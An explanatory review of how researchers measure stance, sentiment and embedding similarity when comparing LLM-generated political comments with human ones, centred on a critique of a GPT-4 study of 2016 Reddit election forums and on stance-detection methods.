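# Measuring stance, sentiment and embedding similarity when comparing machine-generated and human political comments

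## What is compared, and with what

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can write political comments like those people post under news stories and on Reddit, X and Facebook. Researchers generate thousands of these comments and check how closely they resemble what people post. Nobody can read that many attentively, so the checking is mostly automatic. Three measures are common: the political position a comment takes, its emotional tone, and its distance from a real comment after a program has turned both into lists of numbers.

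### Why researchers make the comparison

Much of the demand for these comparisons comes from social simulation. Social scientists have long built agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and researchers observe how the group behaves. Replacing the rules with a language model lets the individuals hold conversations, and this approach has spread fast. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on March 31, 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

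Checks on whether these simulations are realistic have lagged behind. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations, a few of which had more than one main method of validation. Twelve relied mainly on an expert, a paid rater or sometimes another language model judging that the behavior looked human. Fourteen relied mainly on an unmeasured resemblance to a well-known social pattern, and only twelve relied mainly on data from real people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes much of the literature as still offering a handful of chosen transcripts as evidence of realism.

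Looking human is a low standard for generated text. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) argue that people routinely overlook small cues of wording and emotion that distinguish it from human text. Larooij and Törnberg prefer operational validity, a term from the older simulation literature, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for the model's purpose. A simulation of how a quarrel over immigration spreads through a forum needs roughly the right mix of positions, but it can probably work with some stilted prose. The same concern applies beyond comment threads. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had models stand in for survey participants rating political headlines, and the models reproduced the direction of several effects but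 often missed their size.

Other people use generated comments in covert influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reports that the company banned two clusters of accounts that likely originated in China. Operators in one cluster posed as Americans and generated short comments blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Operators in the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and often requested short, colloquial comments in bulk. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, has a section on mass commenting by an Iranian operation. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), those comments cast the United States as the aggressor and Iran as a victim standing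 up to it, and described Israel as an unreliable ally.

These campaigns are easy to overrate. Stories planted in established news outlets appear to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) treats it as an open question whether such operations change public opinion at all. Still, anyone who has to find the comments needs to know how they differ from what ordinary users write. Unlike social scientists, the people who run these campaigns don't need to reproduce a particular person's reply. They only need to promote a message without standing out.

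Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, built simulated versions of 1,186 real X users who were active around the 2024 US presidential election and had them reply to the same tweets those users had answered. The simulations overused partisan hashtags, emojis and charged phrases, which the researchers could detect only by comparing the generated replies with the real ones. They call this generative exaggeration, meaning that the model amplifies a person's most noticeable traits beyond anything in that person's record, and they found more of it in imitations of right-leaning users.

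### The missing comment

In most of these studies, a researcher takes a thread in which a user replied, removes the reply, and gives the model what came before it, perhaps with some of the user's older comments. The model has to reply as that user would, and the researcher compares its reply with the original. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) did this with GPT-4 on Reddit threads from the 2016 US election.

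The studies differ mainly in how much of the conversation the model sees. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, gave the model three earlier tweets with the user's replies, then a fourth tweet to answer. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, tested two versions. In the first, the model saw only the earlier comments in the thread. In the second, it also saw the later ones and had to fill the gap. The second task is easier than a real commenter's, because later replies often reveal what the missing comment was about. Only the first version can be used to forecast how a conversation will go.

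Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, varied the information about the user instead. They held back each user's last reply and gave the model up to 29 earlier exchanges, a short biography that another model had inferred from those exchanges, both, or neither. The last condition is a useful baseline. If a model given no information about the user gets as close to the real reply as one given 29 earlier exchanges, the similarity comes from the post under discussion and is not evidence that the model has captured the person.

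The comment to be predicted must also be kept out of the model's input. Schwager and colleagues excluded the target reply from the text they used to infer the biography, since otherwise the answer would have leaked into the prompt. A subtler leak, through the training data, is harder to prevent. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may complete a social interaction from prior knowledge because its training text contained the episode. An old public thread could well be in that text, and the model may then reproduce the original comment instead of predicting it.

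Even without leaks, nobody should expect the model to reproduce a real comment word for word. One post in Schwager and colleagues' data reported NASA's finding that July had been the hottest month on record. The real user answered "LOL", and the model generated "By a landslide in the land of make believe". Both replies scoff at the news, but they have no words in common. The researchers point out that people vary and that the model cannot see much of what prompts a reply. The same user might also have written something else on another day. The real comment is one sample of what that person could have said, so a fair standard for a generated reply is how close a second human reply would have come to it, which is well short of a perfect match.

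The human side of the comparison also needs scrutiny, because the "real comments" in these studies have been filtered. Schwager and colleagues dropped replies containing links or images and users with fewer than four exchanges. Their Luxembourgish comments came from a news site whose moderators had already removed abuse. Münker and colleagues left out the most prolific repliers, the top 1% in English and the top 5% in German, who on many forums set the tone. Jain and colleagues chose Reddit's r/science because its moderation is strict and its discussion mostly factual. A model that seems far too polite compared with an unmoderated political forum might seem normal compared with any of these samples. Influence operators also now post generated comments from accounts that pose as ordinary people, so a recent sample of "human" comments may include machine-generated ones.

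### One by one, or all together

Researchers can compare generated and real comments in two ways. In a paired comparison, they compare each generated comment with the real comment from the same place in the same thread. In a distributional comparison, they ignore this matching and check whether the two sets are similar overall, for example whether the same share of each opposes a bill.

*Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (Altenburger, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly distinguishes comparing groups from comparing individual comments. Earlier work on personalized models had looked at groups, for instance by testing whether a model's language sounded more like a woman's. Altenburger and colleagues took 10,000 public Facebook posts, each with one human comment, had a model comment on the same posts, and measured how similar the human and generated comments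 on each post were.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose ten threads concern the same bill, and the missing comments are five for it and five against. A model that also writes five for and five against matches the distribution perfectly, but if it puts every supporting comment where an opposing one belongs, and vice versa, none of the pairs agree. A model that writes a similar, moderate comment in every thread may come fairly close to each real comment but lose the variety of the set, which is a common fault. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 simulation studies, most of which checked whether averages matched. Fewer checked the spread, and those that did typically found less diversity in the models than in people.

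There is a small trap in the arithmetic here. Call the score of a real comment *x* and the score of its generated partner *y*, where the score might be how angry each one sounds. Averaged over all the pairs,

mean of (*x* − *y*) = mean of *x* − mean of *y*.

Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same result as subtracting one set's average from the other's, which doesn't require pairing. Jain and colleagues tested whether the average difference was zero for a range of emotions and styles. Pairing can make such a test more sensitive, because it removes variation that both comments inherit from the thread. But the test cannot show that individual comments match. If a model's comments are too angry in half the threads and too calm by the same amount in the rest, the average difference is zero. These errors don't cancel if one averages the absolute differences or counts the pairs that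 agree. Jain and colleagues also counted agreement for each emotion.

Some studies run both kinds of comparison on the same material. Pagan and colleagues scored each generated reply for its similarity to the human reply it was supposed to replace. They also trained a classifier to tell generated replies from an equal number of randomly sampled human messages. Because the classifier had no matched pairs, it could only learn what generated text looks like in general.

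Comparisons also differ in their level of analysis. At the comment level, each text gets its own label or score. At the user level, researchers pool what one person wrote. Nudo and colleagues, for example, averaged the positions in at least 50 tweets per user to estimate each user's political leaning, meaning their general place on a scale from Democrat to Republican. User-level comparisons can also work without matched replies. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), the model sees some of a user's tweets and writes new ones. The researchers compare every new tweet with every real tweet they withheld, to find the nearest real tweet for each generated one and the nearest generated tweet for each real one. They also count how many different real tweets appear as nearest matches, because a model could imitate the same tweet many times and miss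 everything else the user talks about.

Some differences appear only when whole corpora are compared. Nudo and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was as they added more tweets to a set. The models' tweets had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones in small sets but a less varied one in larger sets, because the models kept reusing the same words. Münker and colleagues likewise averaged dozens of linguistic features over each corpus and compared the averages, expecting this to distinguish machine-generated replies that pass as human individually.

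The right level of comparison depends on the claim. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) asks for evidence about the simulated individuals, the mechanisms that connect them and the aggregate outcome, and success at one of these does not establish success at the others. Claiming that a model can stand in for a particular voter requires evidence about that voter's comments, while a study that measures only the balance of opinion in a forum can tolerate considerable error about who said what.

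### Three measures and three comments

Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a named target, such as a candidate or a bill. A classifier, often a language model, assigns the label. The label depends on the target, since one comment can favor a bill and oppose the people who wrote it.

Sentiment is the overall positive or negative emotional tone of a text, whatever its subject. Programs that score it usually return a label (positive, neutral or negative) or a number on a scale from negative to positive.

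Embedding similarity compares texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model assigns to them so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. Researchers usually measure it with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

An invented example shows how these can come apart. Under a post about a border bill there are three comments:

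- **Comment A** (human): "about time, shame it took these clowns three years"
- **Comment B** (generated): "This is a welcome step toward a fair and orderly border"
- **Comment C**: "This is not a welcome step toward a fair and orderly border"

A and B share a stance because both support the bill, but they differ in tone. A is irritated and insults the politicians behind the bill, while B reads like a press release. B and C use nearly all the same words but take opposite stances.

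Let A be the comment that the researcher removed and B the model's attempt to replace it. B would be adequate for counting supporters of the bill but not for studying how angry the forum is, and a regular in the thread might think it sounded like a press release. We therefore need to specify in what respect the comments should be similar before we can judge whether B is a good likeness of A.

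## One study that used all three measures

Cirulli and colleagues, whose work on the 2016 US election came up above, applied stance labels, sentiment labels and embeddings to the same generated comments. Their paper, published in June 2025, describes its method in detail, including the full wording of the user histories they invented. It also has several weaknesses that other researchers could easily repeat.

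### The four conditions

The comments come from two Reddit forums, r/The_Donald for supporters of Donald Trump and r/HillaryClinton for supporters of Hillary Clinton. The researchers selected users who had commented in one of these forums in both 2015 and 2016. They treated the 2015 comments as a record of what each person was like and had a model recreate the 2016 ones. The model had 5,488 comments by 387 users to recreate from r/The_Donald, and 5,220 comments by 100 users from r/HillaryClinton.

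These samples are small and slightly unusual. *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (An, Kwak and colleagues, 2019) reports about 11.6 million comments on r/The_Donald in 2016 and 1.3 million on the Clinton forum. Anyone who commented on r/The_Donald in 2015 was an early member, since the forum only opened that June.

For each comment, the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, the original post and the replies leading up to the gap. The prompt presented the task as a role-playing game. The no-history condition, the baseline, added nothing to the thread. The real-history condition added what the comment's author had written in the forum in 2015, along with the post or comment each reply answered. The supportive condition instead added one invented comment praising the forum's candidate, and the hostile condition added one invented comment attacking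 the candidate.

GPT-4 then labeled the results. For each text it returned three numbers: the stance toward the forum's candidate (1 for, 0 neutral, −1 against), the sentiment (1 positive, 0 neutral, −1 negative), and whether the language was violent (1 or 0). It labeled the real comments, the posts and the users' histories the same way.

The researchers ran each condition five times and averaged the labels. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. At that setting the model writes nearly the same thing each time, so the five runs are of little use for measuring how much its comments vary. However, the researchers also repeated the real-history condition at two higher temperatures and got similar labels.

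### Support came more easily than opposition

Without a history, GPT-4-turbo stayed mostly neutral and leaned slightly toward the forum's candidate. Only 1.8% of its comments on Trump's forum and 0.6% on Clinton's opposed the candidate. Cirulli and colleagues suggest that this small gap arose because more of the posts on Trump's forum were critical of him.

Real histories made the comments more supportive. Opposition almost disappeared, even though GPT-4 had labeled 22.3% of the histories on Trump's forum and 11.0% of those on Clinton's as opposing the candidate. A supportive history made a supportive comment more likely than a neutral history did, but an opposed history rarely led to an opposed comment.

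The results were similar with the invented histories. Over half of the comments supported the candidate when the history was supportive, but fewer than 30% opposed the candidate on either forum when it was hostile. Many comments in both conditions were neutral, so a single partisan example gave the researchers only loose control over what the model wrote.

Cirulli and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 creates consensus more easily than dissent. They offer two possible reasons: OpenAI designed the model to be a helpful assistant, and disagreeing may be harder than agreeing because it usually requires formulating a contrary opinion. They tested neither, and the design allows a simpler explanation. On a forum full of supporters, a supportive history pushes the model in the same direction as the thread, while a hostile history pushes it in the opposite direction. A model that simply matched the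 surrounding comments would produce the same asymmetry. One way to check would be to run both histories on r/politics, a general forum where Trump and Clinton supporters often replied to each other, according to *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021).

It's also unclear how much opposition a realistic imitation should contain. An and colleagues report that both forums banned users who posted criticism of the candidate, so the threads contain little real dissent for comparison. The real comments that the researchers removed were largely neutral toward the candidate, even though most of the posts were favorable. If supporters write mostly neutral comments, opponents may well do the same, so a real opponent might not have exceeded 30% either. The gap between the supportive and hostile conditions is therefore better evidence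 than the low figure for the hostile condition alone.

### Tone and violence

The sentiment of the generated comments partly matched that of the forum. Trump's forum had more negative posts and histories than Clinton's, and GPT-4-turbo's comments there were also more negative in three of the four conditions. But in the hostile condition, negative comments were more common on Clinton's forum, which the researchers found surprising and did not explain. Most generated comments were positive or neutral.

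Another study provides some support for the difference between the two groups of users. De Francisci Morales and colleagues scored replies on r/politics with VADER, a program that rates tone mainly from a list of scored words. On a scale from −1 to 1, replies between Trump supporters averaged 0.013 and those between Clinton supporters averaged 0.058. The difference is small and comes from another forum, but it is in the same direction as the difference in GPT-4's labels.

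Negative posts also tended to draw more negative generated comments on both forums, especially Trump's. The tone of the user's history affected the tone of the comments on Trump's forum but made little difference on Clinton's, where the comments were mostly positive.

GPT-4 labeled at most about 1% of the generated comments as violent in any condition. The example of violent text in the labeling prompt was a crude insult containing no threat, so the label probably covers verbal abuse in general. If so, GPT-4-turbo hardly ever wrote abuse, even when imitating someone hostile.

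### What the embeddings picked up

Cirulli and colleagues read random samples informally, without scoring them, and found it hard, perhaps impossible, to tell the generated comments from the real ones. But readers do seem to notice some signs. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), an experiment in which people judged real and generated Reddit conversations, many participants described the generated ones as too polite and formal, and lacking in slang and profanity. Some also mentioned excessive agreement. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a whole conversation gives a reader more evidence than one comment does, but the claim that readers can't tell the comments apart is among the weakest in Cirulli and colleagues' paper.

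The embeddings of real and generated comments differed clearly. The researchers used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536-number embeddings, then plotted them with t-SNE, which draws them as points on a flat map and is designed to keep similar ones close together. On both forums, the real comments formed one cluster and the generated comments another. Within the generated cluster, comments also grouped by the kind of history in the prompt, except those written without a history, which were scattered throughout. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, but the cosine distances between the original embeddings also set the real texts apart.

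Another map combined the two forums and showed each user's average embedding as a point. The real Trump supporters and real Clinton supporters overlapped in a single cluster, well away from the imitations of either group. On this map, a Trump supporter's writing was closer to a Clinton supporter's than to GPT-4-turbo's imitation of a Trump supporter.

The researchers then trained a linear support vector classifier, which separates groups of points with flat boundaries, to sort the users' average embeddings into five groups: real users and the four kinds of imitation. They used 80% of the embeddings for training and the other 20% for testing, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of embeddings assigned to a group that belonged there with the share of the group's true members that the classifier found.

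| Group | Trump's forum | Clinton's forum |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Generated, real history | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Generated, no history | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Generated, supportive history | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Generated, hostile history | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Overall accuracy was about 79% on both forums, compared with 20% for guessing among five equal groups. Nearly all the mistakes were mix-ups between one kind of imitation and another.

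The scores for real users are impressive, but they apply to users, not single comments. The average user in the sample had 14 comments on Trump's forum and 52 on Clinton's. Averaging that many comments cancels out the peculiarities of each one and makes the writer's habits easier to recognize. A moderator judging one suspicious comment would probably do worse. The Clinton test was also small, with only about 20 real users in each run.

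Cirulli and colleagues also checked whether each imitation was closer to its own real user than a random match would be. Imitations generally passed most often with real histories and with no history, so much of the resemblance probably came from the threads. The imitations based on invented histories were more like one another, which makes sense because in those conditions every user on a given forum had the same example comment.

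Simple counts showed much less than the embeddings did. Sentence length and the use of articles differed little between real and generated text. On Trump's forum, the real users repeated words somewhat more and used more function words. Words such as "the" and "of" made up 26.4% of their text, compared with 23.5% to 25.7% of the imitations. The clearest differences were in sequences of two or three words, so the models and the people differed more in phrasing than in vocabulary.

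The function words also help to rule out the possibility that the clusters reflect only how the text was prepared. The human comments came from *The Reddit Politosphere* (Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert, 2022), a public dataset with both a raw version and a cleaned one that leaves out common words. If the researchers had embedded cleaned human comments and ordinary generated ones, the missing words alone would have separated the two groups. But the human comments here are full of common words, so the researchers must have used the raw text, at least for these counts and presumably for the embeddings too.

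The separation between real and generated users is the study's most secure result because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's labels. The two groups still formed distinct clusters when the researchers switched to a different embedding model and raised the temperature. The separation also makes it unlikely that GPT-4-turbo often recited the original comments from memory.

### How far to trust the labels

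The stance results are less reliable, partly because GPT-4 both wrote the comments and labeled them. A model may mislabel its own text at a different rate from human text, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels. If GPT-4 tends to label its own polite criticism as neutral, the hostile condition contains more opposition than the labels show, and the gap between support and opposition is smaller than reported. We can still say that GPT-4-turbo rarely wrote opposition blunt enough for GPT-4 to label it as such.

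The labeling prompt makes this error more likely. It contained one worked example, the crude insult mentioned above, which the researchers aimed at Clinton or Trump depending on the forum and labeled as opposed, negative and violent. They chose something extreme so that GPT-4 would not refuse to label offensive text, but the example also links opposition with anger. A labeler that learned this association would miss polite criticism, the kind GPT-4-turbo writes, and might count angry supporters as opponents.

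The labels for the real histories suggest that the second error may have happened too. GPT-4 labelled 22.3% of the histories on r/The_Donald as opposing Trump, which is strange because the forum's rules, as De Francisci Morales and colleagues quote them, were "Trump Supporters Only". An and colleagues provide a rough check. Among users with at least ten comments in 2016, only 0.6% on r/The_Donald had a negative average score, meaning that other members voted their comments down more than up, compared with 4.7% on the Clinton forum. Votes are an imperfect sign of stance, and moderation may have been looser in 2015. Still, Trump's forum had a smaller share of unwelcome users than Clinton's by this measure, but twice the share of opponents by GPT-4's labels.

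If many of those "opposed" histories really belonged to angry Trump supporters, GPT-4-turbo was right not to write opposition for them. The study's most striking contrast, between the opposed histories and the almost complete lack of opposed comments, would then be partly the result of labeling errors. I don't think anyone can settle this from the paper's data without reading a sample of the histories.

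GPT-4 also produced the stance and sentiment labels in one answer, after an example in which the two matched, so the sentiment label is not an independent check on the stance label. This weakens Cirulli and colleagues' use of the scarcity of negative sentiment as further evidence that the model that generated the comments prefers consensus.

Another problem is that GPT-4 judged stance toward only one candidate on each forum. A comment on r/The_Donald calling for Clinton's imprisonment is partisan, but it may not mention Trump, and GPT-4 could reasonably label it neutral. GPT-4 was also given each comment without its thread, so a reply like "exactly this" would probably be labeled neutral whatever it endorsed. Some of the neutral comments were surely not political. Hofmann and colleagues classed r/The_Donald as a political forum in 2015, when their classifier judged at least two-thirds of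 its comments to be political, but not in later years. The labels don't distinguish these cases, so they don't show that the real users were politically neutral. They can still be used to compare how often comments openly took a side on the forum's own candidate.

The label measures support for the candidate, which is different from consensus among commenters. If a visitor criticizes Trump and the simulated user defends him, GPT-4 labels the reply as supporting the candidate, even though the two disagree. The finding is therefore better described as a preference for the forum's candidate than for agreement.

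### A former president in 2016

The invented histories don't fit the dates of the threads, which are from 2016, when Trump had never held office. The supportive comment for r/The_Donald calls for getting him "back" and praises the economy under him, while the hostile one condemns his "entire time in office" and warns against electing him again. The supportive Clinton comment has a milder version of the problem, since it complains that she should have been president in the first place. GPT-4-turbo therefore had to imitate someone who seemed to be writing years after the conversation. This may have made its comments vaguer, which would increase the number of neutral ones.

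The hostile Clinton comment contains no such slip, but opposition on her forum also stayed below 30%, so the wrong dates can't be the main reason for the weak opposition there. They do make the exact percentages and comparisons between the forums unreliable. For example, when the researchers averaged stance by user, the hostile history moved the comments further toward opposition on Trump's forum than on Clinton's. That difference might reflect something about the model, or just the wording of two different invented comments.

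For the same reason, the study is weak evidence against political bias. Cirulli and colleagues found no strong difference between the forums and contrasted this with earlier work in which GPT leaned left on a questionnaire. But the forums differed in their posts, users and invented histories, and any of these differences could have hidden a bias.

The invented comments also read like campaign material. They are grammatical, earnest and free of slang, and a model told to imitate their author will tend to write the same way. This probably contributed to the separate clusters for the supportive and hostile conditions, but it can't explain why real comments were also separate from imitations based on real comment histories or on no comment history.

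### One model, now retired

Other models distort users differently. Nudo and colleagues found that, for users they had classed as politically neutral, the share of neutral tweets in the imitations fell from 71% to 13% once the models were given examples of the user's writing. The larger Gemini model was an exception. GPT-4-turbo also became more partisan when given a user's history, but it still wrote many neutral comments, and almost all of the shift was toward the forum's candidate.

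Cirulli and colleagues' percentages describe GPT-4-turbo under these prompts, not the models of 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026 as the model's shutdown date, and by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6 models as replacements even for GPT-5. Finding out whether current models are as reluctant to dissent would require repeating the experiment, preferably with human readers checking the labels.

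## Political stance and leaning

Much of the doubt about Cirulli and colleagues' results concerns what GPT-4 labeled, which was support for one candidate. Readers could easily mistake this for party loyalty, but a model that matches people on one can still differ greatly from them on the other.

### What the label refers to

Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines a stance as the answer a person would give to a proposition, such as "Congress should pass the border bill". A text expresses that stance if a human reader who knows the context would infer the answer from it. The researcher must therefore choose the proposition, or at least the target, before labeling anything. Burnham also rules out guesses about subjects a text doesn't discuss. A post about gun rights may hint at its author's view of abortion, but it expresses no stance on abortion.

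Stance toward a candidate is different from support for a party. In *PolitiSky24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) labeled over 8,000 politically active Bluesky users as favoring, opposing or neither, separately for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. A user can therefore oppose both candidates, but a single scale from Democrat to Republican would put that user in the middle, next to people who never discuss either one.

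Party is a better guide to stance among politicians. Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, hand-scored 200 tweets by members of Congress about Joe Biden or Trump, and the scores had a 0.87 correlation with the stance predicted from the member's party. Inferring stance from party is riskier for ordinary commenters, who have no party line to follow.

Political leaning is broader still, since it covers a person's views on many subjects. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, asked seven language models whether the user who wrote a forum post was on the left or the right, and checked the answers against the users' self-declared leanings. Given only the post, the models were right 34% to 42.5% of the time. This is below the 50% expected from guessing between left and right, but the models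 could also answer "unknown", and many posts probably gave no clue. With a summary of the user's other posts, accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 74%.

Sucu and colleagues call their task stance detection, but they measured the author's political leaning. The summaries included a guess at that leaning, which the models could copy. A similar leak would bias a comparison of generated and human comments. If a labeler is told that a comment imitates a conservative, it may label the comment conservative regardless of its content, which would make the imitation look better than it is.

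A person's private belief is also distinct from the stance they express. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared survey answers from 1,129 people with the stances inferred from their tweets. People who declared a position in the survey usually got the matching label, but for some targets, many people labelled "pro" or "anti" had not given that answer in the survey. Joseph and colleagues attribute the mismatches to changes of mind, differences in what surveys and tweets measure, and mistakes by respondents and annotators. Comparing comments can therefore show whether a model expresses the same stances as people, but not whether it would answer a poll or vote as they would.

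### Four kinds of difficult comment

Sucu and colleagues give this example of sarcasm: "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" Taken literally, the comment supports the tax cut. Most readers would hear opposition, mainly because of "for the rich", but they couldn't be certain without knowing the author.

The choice of proposition can make sarcasm harder to interpret. Burnham illustrates his definition with a tweet by Trump: "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!" He concludes that the tweet implies support for global warming. That reading seems too literal, since the tweet is more naturally a joke about people who worry about the climate. A more useful proposition to test would be "Trump thinks global warming is a serious problem", and most readers would infer from the tweet that he does not.

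A comment calling Biden a disaster opposes Biden but doesn't mention Trump. Counting it as support for Trump is an assumption, though often a reasonable one in a two-candidate race. Human labelers don't apply such assumptions consistently. Burnham found two tweets in a standard hand-labeled dataset that both sided with Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster that had quarreled with Trump. The labelers marked one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew about the quarrel. It is safer to label the stance toward each candidate separately and combine the labels afterwards, so that readers can see the assumption.

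**Replies that depend on the parent comment.** Replies like "exactly this" seem to need the thread for context, but a labeler given the thread has to keep track of who said what. Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Political DEBATE*, tested classifiers on quote tweets, in which one person comments on another's tweet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models available, had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.29, where 1 means perfect labels and about 0 means guessing. Two much smaller models that the researchers had trained on such tweets scored 0.62 and 0.88.

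Other results on context are mixed. In *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026) added surrounding posts from the same Reddit thread to the prompt. The F1 score for stance rose from 0.78 to 0.84 for one Llama model but fell from 0.81 to 0.78 for GPT-4.1. The posts being classified averaged 106 words, so most could probably be understood without context. One-line replies should benefit more from it. The human and generated comments need the same amount of context.

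**Comments with no position.** The neutral class can include comments that never mention the target, factual questions about it, comments that both praise and criticize it, and comments whose stance is too subtle for the labeler to detect. People find it hard to separate neutral comments from those that take a side. In Togay and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed on the target of 183 posts but disagreed on the stance. In 149 of these, one annotator chose neutral and the other chose a side. The remaining 34 were disagreements between positive and negative.

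The size of the neutral class also depends heavily on how researchers pick the texts. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026), about 26% of tweets had no stance in a collection about politicians and public issues, compared with 80% in a German collection about Covid measures. A neutral share of 50% in machine-generated comments can therefore be judged high or low only by comparison with the share in human comments from the same threads, labeled by the same rule.

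### How a program assigns the label

A supervised classifier, the oldest method in common use, learns from hand-labeled text. A researcher collects comments about one target, has people label them, and sets some aside. The researcher then trains a general language model to match the human labels on the rest and tests it on the comments set aside. In Burnham's tests on tweets about Trump, a model already adapted to political tweets reached 85% accuracy, compared with 81% for a similar model without that adaptation and 77% for the best method based on word counts.

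Researchers can train the classifier to use contextual knowledge, such as what praising Univision implied about Trump. But Burnham recommends at least 1,000 to 2,000 labeled examples, and researchers usually need a new set for each new stance target.

An entailment model makes most of this work unnecessary. The researcher pairs each comment with a short statement, such as "The author of this text supports Trump", and the model estimates the probability that the statement is true given the comment. To measure stance toward a different target, the researcher only has to change the statement.

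Researchers have to choose how to turn the model's probabilities into labels. Suppose the model gives "supports Trump" a probability of 0.45, "opposes Trump" 0.30 and "is neutral toward Trump" 0.25. The comment counts as support if the researcher tests all three statements and takes the highest, but not if they test only the first and require at least 0.5. This choice can shift the neutral share of a corpus, so papers should report it. Burnham also advises rewording the statements to see whether the results change. He got coefficients between 0.62 and 0.66 with nine wordings of support for Trump, a reassuringly narrow range.

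Burnham and colleagues trained Political DEBATE, a pair of entailment models, on political documents with two possible labels, entailed or not entailed. A comment that does not entail "The author supports Trump" might oppose him or be unrelated to him, so separating opposition from neutrality takes a second statement. A language model wrote only 1,363 of the roughly 200,000 documents in the whole dataset. The researchers also removed documents when GPT-4 or GPT-4o disagreed with the original label, which probably removed many ambiguous ones. High scores on the remaining documents are therefore weak evidence of how well the models classify messy or machine-generated comments.

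A researcher can also prompt a language model with the comment, the target and the allowed labels, then read the label from its answer. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers more repeatable, and some software can restrict them to the allowed labels. The model contains information about politicians and events, so it can often interpret a nickname or an allusion that an entailment model would miss. However, results can be hard to reproduce because companies change and retire their models.

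More information in the prompt doesn't always help. Beck and colleagues averaged results over four models, each prompted with ten labeled examples. On the tweets about politicians and public issues, adding a short description of the target raised the F1 score by about 4 points, while adding other tweets by the same user lowered it by about 5. The models had trouble distinguishing useful background from irrelevant material.

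### How accurate the labels are

Griswold and colleagues tested all these methods, along with simple word lists, on 626 tweets by ordinary users about Biden, Trump or both. Two people had scored how negative or positive each tweet was toward each candidate it named, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among methods given no extra training, GPT-4o had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.783. The best result from a word list or smaller model was 0.54, on tweets that mentioned only Biden. On tweets naming both candidates, one word list had a slightly negative correlation with the human scores for Biden. Training on hand-scored tweets improved GPT-4o only a little.

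Correlation is a lenient test for our purposes. A labeler that scored every tweet 0.3 lower than people did would correlate perfectly with them but make the tweets look more hostile than they were. Griswold and colleagues also found that models generally did better on Trump than on Biden. For congressional tweets, one version of the GPT-4o prompt gave correlations of 0.88 for Trump and 0.80 for Biden. Researchers comparing imitated Trump supporters with imitated Biden supporters could mistake this gap for a difference between the two groups.

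Togay and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to identify the target as well as the stance. They took 1,084 posts from r/NeutralPolitics, a strictly moderated forum for evidence-based discussion, and had two annotators per post choose from a list of 138 targets. Both annotators chose the same target for 568 posts, and in 385 of those they also gave the same stance. An expert then checked 200 of the agreed posts, which became the test set.

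The best system was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, prompted with a few examples and descriptions of the targets. Its F1 score was 0.76 for targets and 0.87 for stance. These scores probably overstate its performance on comments in general, since the test set included only posts on which people had agreed. In a sample of 20 disputed posts, o3 matched the expert on 12, gave a reasonable alternative on 3 and was wrong on 5.

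Many of o3's mistakes came from reading too much into a post. It named a target in about 40% of the posts where the annotators had found none. When it chose the right target, it correctly labeled 93% of positive posts and 88% of negative ones but only 69% of neutral ones. In one post, the writer asked why the Democratic Party doesn't treat campaign finance reform as a major issue. The annotators labeled the post neutral toward the party, but o3 labeled it negative.

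Some of the errors are arguable. Another post supported social programs and complained about Republican military spending. The annotators recorded support for social spending, while o3 recorded opposition to the Republican Party. The post expresses both stances, but the answer format allowed only one. Researchers who fix their targets in advance avoid this problem, but they miss whatever else a comment supports or attacks.

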